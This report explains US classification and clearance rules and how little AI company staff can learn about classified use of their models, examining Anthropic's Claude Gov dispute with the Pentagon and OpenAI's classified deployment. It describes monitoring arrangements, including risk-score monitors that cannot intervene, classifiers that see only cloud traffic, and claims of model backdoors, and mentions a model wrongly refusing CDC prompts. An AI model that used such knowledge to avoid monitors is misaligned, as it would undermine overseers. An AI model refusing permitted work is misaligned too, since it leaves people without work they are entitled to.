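# Classified government use of frontier AI models and what company employees can know about it

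## What clearance rules let a company's employees know

Several American companies that build frontier AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also supply them to the US military and intelligence agencies. Some of these models run on classified networks, which carry information the government protects because its release could damage national security. The law may forbid an engineer who spent a year training a model from learning what an intelligence analyst asked it. Whatever her rank or knowledge of the model, she may learn this only if the government has judged her trustworthy, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she needs the information for a government task.

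Supporters of an employee right to know want companies to tell their staff how customers use the models, how the company has altered a model for a particular customer, and what standing instructions the model is given. Without these facts, staff cannot compare a company's public promises with its practice or sensibly decide whether to object or leave. Management could disclose most of this immediately for ordinary commercial work, but it lacks the authority to disclose some of it for classified work. How much it can disclose there depends on an executive order, a regulation for contractors and the terms of the contracts.

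### How information becomes classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on 29 December 2009, sets three levels of classification. Information is Top Secret if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Confidential if damage is expected but neither qualifier applies. At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

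Expected harm is one of four conditions for classifying information. The person classifying it must have original classification authority, which the president, the vice president, agency heads and other designated officials hold or can delegate in writing. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, including military plans and operations, intelligence activities and methods, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. It must also be "owned by, produced by or for," or under the control of, the US government. This last condition matters most for an AI company because it separates the company's own knowledge from the government's.

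A company therefore cannot classify anything on its own initiative. Its cleared employees do apply markings, which the order calls derivative classification. They carry existing markings forward when they summarize a classified document, or they follow a classification guide in which an agency has listed the facts to protect. If an employee writes something new that she thinks needs classifying, she must protect it and send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. The guidance for a given contract usually reaches the company on DD Form 254, which the Department of Defense instructions for the form describe as the principal authorized means of giving a contractor its classification guidance.

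The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to. An uncleared engineer can do little to enforce these limits. Only people who already have authorized access can formally challenge a classification, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system, considers complaints from people outside government, but someone who has never seen a document can hardly explain why it is wrongly marked.

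### How a person gets access

The order allows a person access to classified information on three conditions: an agency has found her eligible, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she has a need-to-know. A clearance meets only the first condition, so someone with a Top Secret clearance has no general permission to read Top Secret material.

The usual nondisclosure agreement is Standard Form 312, which FAS's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reproduces along with the statutes behind it. The signer promises never to divulge classified information to anyone unless she has verified that the government has authorized the recipient. The promise covers classified information whether it is marked or unmarked, written or spoken. It continues after her job and clearance end, unless the government releases her in writing. She also signs over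 to the government any payment from a disclosure that breaches the agreement. An employee who joins a classified project thus owes the government a personal duty that her employer cannot waive.

Need-to-know has two official definitions. The executive order defines it as a determination within the executive branch that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. The definition for contractors is in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs classified work in private industry. Under *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, an authorized holder of the information determines whether the recipient requires it for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program." That holder can be a colleague at the same company. An employee who is curious, or who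 wants to check that her employer keeps its word, does not qualify on those grounds because she is not performing a task under the contract. She may well qualify if the contract assigns her to monitor the model or investigate its failures. The wording of the contract can therefore increase or reduce the number of employees who know.

Before any of its employees may see classified material, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company as an organization is eligible for access. A company cannot apply for one itself. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company when it needs access to take part in a contract or bid. The company must legally exist and be located in the United States, have a record of integrity, and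 not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree the government considers inconsistent with the national interest. A cleared company may not advertise its clearance, although it may advertise jobs that need a cleared person.

Three officials at the company must hold clearances: a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official who runs the program against insider threats. The procedures in the same part of the eCFR require the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations," so at least one person in authority always knows something about the classified work. That person need not be the chief executive of the whole group, because the government assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately, and a company may formally exclude directors and other influential officials from access. Being informed of the facility's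 operations also does not mean seeing what government users type into a model on the government's own premises. The duty is part of a set of security rules meant to stop information from getting out.

### Why a company cannot clear everyone

An AI company that worries about secrecy among its own staff cannot respond by putting all of them through the clearance process. *Contingent Offers on an Unawarded Contract*, from ClearedJobs.Net, a recruiting site for cleared workers, quotes the regulation, which requires contractors to limit their requests "to the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for operational efficiency." They may not build up a reserve of cleared people for whom they have no classified work. Similarly, the executive order requires agencies to establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance procedure.

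Citizenship is a further barrier, especially for companies that recruit researchers from all over the world. The Pentagon's personnel security regulation, in a June 2024 copy at CustomsMobile, limits clearance eligibility to US citizens. As an exception, a non-citizen may receive a limited access authorization for a specific program if she has expertise that no cleared or clearable citizen can supply. Under Part 117, this authorization covers Confidential or Secret information but not Top Secret. A non-citizen who designed half of a model's training process might conceivably qualify, but her team as a whole would not.

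Employees cannot get around these rules by going to court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Trident submarine base in Washington State, partly because of his criminal record. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the merits of the clearance decision. Justice Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance," and that granting one is a discretionary act by the executive branch, which may resolve doubts in favor of national security.

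*Egan* concerned a federal worker. Contractors' employees have a separate process, in which someone whom the Pentagon proposes to deny a clearance can request a hearing before an administrative judge. This doesn't help most employees of an AI company, because nobody has grounds to put them forward for a clearance in the first place. Even if every employee had a clearance, need-to-know would still limit which projects each of them could learn about.

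### What a cleared employee risks by telling colleagues

A cleared engineer who describes a classified use of the model to an uncleared colleague has made an unauthorized disclosure, even if both work for the supplier and the colleague wrote the code they are discussing. The government can revoke her clearance, and if she works on a classified project, she will usually lose her job too. The executive order provides for sanctions against contractors' employees as well as government officials.

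An employee who discloses classified information may also have committed a crime. Congress has never made every such disclosure an offense; it passed a bill to do so in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it. Prosecutors instead use several narrower statutes, most often section 793 of the federal criminal code in leak cases. Under that section, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, a person who willfully gives national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. Whether section 793 applies depends on the nature of the information, and the statute does not mention classification markings. Section 798 carries the same maximum and covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, so it would be relevant to work for the National Security Agency. Section 1924 allows up to five years for removing classified documents without authority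 and with the intent to keep them in an unauthorized place. Under section 794, passing defense information to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some circumstances, death.

Congress has written separate whistleblower statutes for reports of wrongdoing to authorized recipients. Colleagues, as such, are not among them.

### Three kinds of fact

How government users employ a model on a classified network is usually classified, but what the company built before delivering the model usually is not. The contract's terms are often unclassified too, although most employees never see them.

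If a company trains a model with its own money, on its own computers, for sale to anyone, the government does not own, commission or control the resulting knowledge. The training methods and test results therefore fail the executive order's ownership test, and no official can classify them under the order, even if they would be valuable to a foreign rival. Management decides who in the company may see them. The chief exception is information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act protects a category called Restricted Data, which Part 117 defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. The definition has no ownership condition, so a company that tests whether its model can help design a bomb may produce protected information even without a government contract.

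A government version, which the company has trained or configured for government customers, is a harder case. If the company removes some of a model's refusals because a contract calls for it, it is arguably producing information "for" the government, which may meet the ownership test. An official would still have to place the information in one of the listed categories and identify the damage that disclosure would do. If the company trains on classified documents, their markings also apply to anything that reproduces the material, and the company would have to treat the model accordingly. If no official has classified the information and the company hasn't trained on classified documents, management has no classification reason to keep staff from knowing that a government version exists or how its refusals differ. It may have commercial reasons, and employees who hear "that's classified"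 can fairly ask whether the reason is classification or commercial.

Part 117 uses the potentially confusing term "classified contract" for any contract whose performance requires access to classified information, "even when the contract document and the contract provisions are not classified." The clauses on permitted uses, on the supplier's right to suspend service or on who monitors the model may therefore be unclassified even though the work they govern is classified. The contracting agency decides whether any part, such as a description of the mission, needs a classified annex. Some of the rest may count as controlled unclassified information, which agencies don't classify but whose circulation they limit. Any other secrecy about the terms is business confidentiality between the agency and the company. Some terms have been released under the Freedom of Information Act, which would not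 have happened if officials had classified them.

Facts about use are the questions analysts ask the model, the files they give it, its answers, and the purposes these serve. Government personnel produce this material on government systems, so it meets the ownership test, and intelligence work and military operations are both on the order's list of categories. The agency decides whether to classify it, normally in advance through a classification guide. Many classified networks are also air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet or the supplier's systems, so the company may have no record of use to share.

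Still, a fact does not become classified just because it arose on a classified network. A holiday schedule edited with a model on a Secret system, for example, need not be classified. The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not, and encourages them to prepare unclassified versions where practicable. An agency could therefore approve a simple statement for the company's employees, such as that a model is in use for translation and logistics, but the order does not require it to. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A table of monthly usage by agency and location might fall under that provision even if each figure seemed harmless, and the company would have to ask the government before circulating it.

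### The contracts behind the company cases

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The office's announcement listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of use. It also listed several platforms through which Pentagon staff already had access to AI models, including the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analyzing data and planning operations. Staff can therefore use a model through another contractor's software, which puts one more organization between the model's engineers and its users.

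The announcement did not give the work's classification level. The Pentagon and its suppliers usually describe this with Impact Levels, a scale the Defense Information Systems Agency uses to sort cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 7 is a looser label that officials and vendors use for Top Secret environments, and it does not appear in the agency's standard public guide. Both levels describe the data and its protection, so an employee who knows only the level cannot tell what a model is used for. A model on an Impact Level 6 network might summarize maintenance reports or help choose targets.

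The 2026 contracts introduce another standard, "any lawful use", under which a supplier may not forbid a use that the law allows. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made it general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also asked for AI models at all classification levels for three million civilian and military personnel, and for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon meets the 30-day target, the model on the classified network will often be closely related to the one the company's staff released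 to the public a month earlier.

The new "any lawful use" standard makes a company's published usage policy less informative for its employees, though it is a rule about permission and doesn't directly take information away from anyone. When a supplier can forbid a use, its employees can read the policy and get some idea of what a government customer does with the model. Under the new standard, they would have to know what the government considers lawful, which government lawyers decide, sometimes in classified opinions.

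President Trump extended part of this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He directed agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that military and intelligence personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use". Agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance with the Constitution and privacy law, and the memorandum gives suppliers no role in checking it. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so uncleared employees cannot read all of the policy that governs their company's product.

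A supplier needs the government's approval for a material change to a deployed system, but the memorandum also lets agencies customize commercial models internally without requiring them to tell the supplier what they changed. An engineer at the supplier may therefore have no way of finding out how a model behaves now, even if she knows exactly how it behaved at delivery.

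## Anthropic: a supplier that says it cannot see how Claude is used

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified US government networks, according to the National Law Review. It had a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms early in 2026 and sued. The lawsuits produced evidence about how much suppliers can see of a model after they hand it over, which they rarely discuss in public. Anthropic says it cannot see what Pentagon users ask Claude, and the government has not disputed this.

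### Claude Gov and the rules that apply to it

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's government version, in March 2025, and the company announced it that June. Anthropic gave access only to people who work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the models can run in Top Secret environments.

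Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified material, better understands intelligence and defense documents, is stronger in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interprets cybersecurity data better. Of these four changes, only the first loosens a restriction. An ordinary Claude model may refuse to work with a document marked Secret because it can't distinguish a leaked document from one an analyst is authorized to read.

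Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models," but its announcement gave no results. A model trained to refuse less could take the same tests and score differently, so an employee would need the scores to know how far Claude Gov departs from the public model.

The company's published constitution, which describes the values and conduct it trains Claude to adopt, is not a reliable guide either. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some models trained for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Claude Gov appears to be one of these, but Anthropic neither confirmed this nor ruled it out when it announced the model.

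The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) provides firmer evidence about the usage policy. In the order, issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic runs safeguards on the commercial Claude that detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for prompts but can't intervene or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic can't read the scores.

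The Pentagon used Claude through companies that had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited Anthropic's two red lines, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit," because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Staff who read that Anthropic forbids these two uses therefore learn only that its customers have promised to avoid them, because the company cannot check whether they do.

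In a minor episode in 2025, Anthropic learned that its commercial model was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency do its job. Customers report refusals because they want them fixed, but they have no such reason to contact the supplier when the model does what they ask.

### The route from Anthropic to the analyst

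A contractor and a cloud provider usually stand between Anthropic and a government user. When Anthropic announced its $200 million Pentagon agreement in July 2025, it said that Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, a contractor that builds data-analysis software for the military, and that Claude Gov ran on infrastructure from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud provider test it, and analysts use it through the contractor's software.

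Anthropic knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in Anthropic's tests. The Pentagon controls the systems where its staff type prompts. It is less clear how much Palantir and Amazon can see, because neither Anthropic's announcements nor Lin's statement of the undisputed facts covers it. Palantir presumably knows what its tools are for, but its engineers may not be able to read what an analyst types. Lin also did not identify who can read the risk scores.

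Anthropic does receive some information. Under the July 2025 agreement, the two sides were to exchange performance data and "operational feedback," and to develop prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the company had supported the military. The company also holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting, so some of its staff can lawfully hear classified details when a task requires it. Management can therefore describe the broad kinds of use, but it depends on its customers for anything more specific and has no records of its own to check their accounts.

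### The question to Palantir

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid. Press reports later linked Claude to the operation and said that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. An account in the California lawsuit appears to describe the same episode, but it names neither Palantir nor the raid.

The Pentagon's account comes from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic. In a memorandum of 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, and that the company's contract with the main contractor clearly permitted that use. He added in a court declaration on 17 March that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a vendor of operational support software, which he took as questioning whether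 the use was proper. In the memorandum, he presented the incident as the last in a series that had turned Anthropic from a difficult negotiating partner into an unacceptable threat.

On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations." Before the Pentagon acted against the company, he had also told officials that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the situation Michael described. The Pentagon does not dispute that he told them this.

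It remains unclear what the executive asked and in what spirit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, thought the operation immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. The government's evidence that the comment implied disapproval is therefore Michael's own description of a conversation between two companies, and it is hard to give that description much weight without knowing the words used.

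The episode matters for employees' right to know even if Anthropic's question was innocent. Anthropic can't read the prompts, so asking the contractor was one of its few ways to find out what its model had done. The Pentagon then counted the question as a reason to distrust the company. Managers at other suppliers may well hesitate to pass on similar questions from their own staff.

### What Anthropic told the courts

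Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behavior, during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He described the model as a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors." To rebut these claims, Anthropic had to prove that it had little control over the model.

The main witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. According to his declaration, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A deployed model does not change on its own. Anthropic can't send it updates the way a software company would, so it has to train a new model, and the Pentagon must approve the replacement. Testers give the new model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic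 does not run or supervise these tests, and takes part only by responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude after deployment, S&P Global reported. He also admitted having no evidence that the company could update the model on Pentagon systems without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way. Anthropic repeated the claim in April in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., according to Newsday. By the time Lin ruled in August, the government had not claimed that the audit had found any tampering.

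Anthropic had an obvious motive to present itself as powerless, because the Pentagon was accusing it of wanting control. But the Pentagon ran the systems and had good reason to look for a hidden connection, and it did not produce one. This makes the evidence stronger than a company's claims about itself would normally be. The evidence applies to Claude on Pentagon systems under the arrangements at the time, and another supplier could negotiate different terms.

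When asked whether the military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Iran, Amodei reportedly said he did not know, which fits this evidence. If Ramasamy's description is right, Amodei could have found out only from someone in the government or at a contractor, even with his clearance.

### The supply chain risk designation

The contract dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon personnel access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses," a version of the standard that Hegseth made general policy in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its two red lines.

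Amodei's argument for keeping them was partly technical. He wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He said the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The company did have this kind of knowledge, because it trained and tested the models before delivery.

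Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defense. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

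A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems, and Congress created it to guard against sabotage. Hegseth formalized Anthropic's designation on 3 March under section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

### Two courts, two readings

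Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions." She read the section as covering covert acts, and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms.

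She also pointed to government conduct that was hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a likely saboteur. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formalized the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos.

The America First Policy Institute, a policy group that backed the Pentagon, criticized the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." That objection holds even if the vendor has no remote switch, because a model can refuse a task as a result of its training, whether or not the vendor is watching.

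Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at oral argument in Washington in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines." At least two of the three judges seemed to think the main worry remained even though Anthropic had shown that it couldn't interfere with Claude during an operation.

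On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, Judge Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

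The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic over the contract term and noted that the department had kept negotiating after the company published its views on AI safety. Lin had read the continued negotiations as evidence that the government's security fears weren't genuine.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", limit its meaning to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. Her reading seems more natural for a law against sabotage, but the majority's binds the Pentagon's suppliers for now.

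Lin's decision doesn't cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld, because the two courts ruled on different statutes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

### Claude leaves the classified networks

The Pentagon began replacing Claude before the courts had finished. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved from Claude to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of September. These estimates come from the official who wrote the risk memorandum behind the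 designation, and the move was still under way when he gave them.

Business Today reported that on 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement giving federal, state and local civilian agencies a 40 percent discount on usage of several Claude products. The agreement includes environments for sensitive but unclassified work, but it does not change the Pentagon's designation.

The removal of Claude doesn't give Anthropic's employees any new information about how the Pentagon used it. The company never had the Pentagon's prompts or the model's answers, and it doesn't receive them when the contract ends. Anyone who wants to know whether Claude helped plan a particular strike in the spring of 2026 would still have to ask the government.

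### What a right to know could draw on after delivery

If Anthropic gave every employee a right to know how customers use its models, management would have little to tell them about what happened after Claude was delivered to the Pentagon's classified systems. Getting security clearances for more employees wouldn't solve this, because a clearance lets a person receive information but doesn't create a record at the company. Management could still tell employees about the government usage policy, the changes it made in training and what customers had asked for, except for anything the government has classified.

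However, Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used partly because of how the system is designed. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores. A contract could give Anthropic a periodic count of high-risk prompts, without their content, if the Pentagon agreed and reviewed each count for classified information. It could also place Anthropic engineers with security clearances alongside the users. OpenAI claims that its own arrangements let it verify how the government uses its models.

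The D.C. Circuit did not rule on monitoring, but its decision probably makes demands for it riskier. Section 4713 mentions extracting data alongside manipulation. If a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, the government could argue that it can "extract data" without meaning harm too, and a supplier that receives a log of prompts would be extracting data in the ordinary sense of the words. The National Law Review similarly concludes that other common features might make a company count as a risk, such as a provider's ability to cut off a customer for not paying or a developer's ability to send out updates.

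Michael said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California understood this as an offer to be flexible, while Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain." Anthropic would have learned about at least a few specific uses of Claude from such calls, and the Pentagon listed the proposal among its reasons for the designation. A supplier with access to logs would also give up the defense that served Anthropic best in California, that it had no access at all.

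This inference has limits, because the majority objected to restrictions on what Claude would do, and a supplier can watch how a customer uses a model without restricting anything. The Pentagon would also find it hard to call a data feed a security risk after agreeing to it in a contract. Having no access did not save Anthropic in Washington, so seeing nothing gives a supplier only limited protection. The risk is greatest for a company that makes visibility a condition of supply after the Pentagon has said no, particularly if it also wants to use what it learns to enforce its own red lines.

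## OpenAI: cleared engineers and researchers inside a classified deployment

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's. Anthropic says it can't see what classified users ask Claude, but OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon respects its red lines, because it runs monitoring software around its models and has employees with clearances on the project. If so, at least a few OpenAI employees know something about how the military uses its models. Whether their colleagues can learn any of it depends on a contract that OpenAI has published only in part.

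### How OpenAI came to accept "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon dates from June 2025. The Pentagon later extended it by a year, to June 2027, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that, at the time, every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to put AI models to "all lawful uses". OpenAI first accepted this for ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil platform. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company offered the military the same ChatGPT that the public uses, so the model could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then spent months on security testing before approving the product for unclassified work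 on 31 August.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to let the Pentagon use the company's models on classified networks for all legal purposes, but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into OpenAI's own systems, according to a New York Times account summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* quotes his explanation that Anthropic failed to get a deal because it "seemed more focused on specific prohibitions in the contract, rather than citing applicable laws." The limits on military use therefore depend less on a policy that OpenAI's staff can read and more on software that few of them can observe in use.

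### What the contract permits

A day after the deal, OpenAI set out its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its three red lines rule out mass surveillance inside the United States, AI control of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

To protect these lines, OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It runs the safety stack around the models and says it keeps full discretion over that stack. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI also points to the contract and has quoted two paragraphs from it.

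Those paragraphs are narrower than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Similarly, the ban on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval. The original surveillance text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities." An employee who has read only the red lines could easily believe that the contract forbids every AI-directed weapon, but the quoted clause forbids only those that existing rules already forbid.

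OpenAI says the government can't loosen these limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). It gives no date for Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering, or for the other "applicable DoD directives". Another clause may specify that the contract refers to the current versions of those too, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

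The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is a real obstacle, since a weapon that depends on a distant server can fail when an enemy jams its connection. Still, a model in the cloud could pick targets for a weapon that attacks using its own software, and the published terms don't specify whether that counts as directing the weapon. The Decoder points to a similar gap in Altman's principle of "human responsibility for the use of force." Anthropic had asked for human oversight, which requires someone to act before a weapon fires, whereas a commander can assign responsibility afterward.

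### The addition on surveillance and intelligence agencies

The first version of the contract mentioned only "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reproduced. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data.

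The added language closes an important gap. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had claimed on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting this kind of data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap, and a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called them "the get out of jail free card." Agencies that spy on foreigners also sweep up Americans' communications, which they call incidental collection and consider legal.

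Altman also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract. OpenAI repeated the assurance, but it isn't in the contract language the company published. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained it. Carson co-founded a political fundraising group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't a neutral critic. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only releasing the contract could settle the matter. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation of the terms but then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

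An employee who searches public spending records for her company's military work may also miss much of it. In his Substack newsletter, Poulson describes an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations and is not an intelligence agency. He says the Pentagon prefers to buy AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and don't have to appear on the government's main spending website.

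### What a classifier can detect

OpenAI says that the way it deploys the models will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly through classifiers that it runs and updates itself. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes these as small models that monitor large ones and potentially block an action.

A classifier can check only the traffic that passes through it. The cloud-only rule helps because every request goes to a server, where OpenAI can put its own software between the user and the model. If a copy of the model ran on a disconnected drone, OpenAI couldn't count on seeing anything. This argument for cloud-only deployment is the strongest part of OpenAI's claim. But Claude Gov also had a monitor that scored prompts, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores, so a company learns nothing from a classifier unless someone there can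 see the results.

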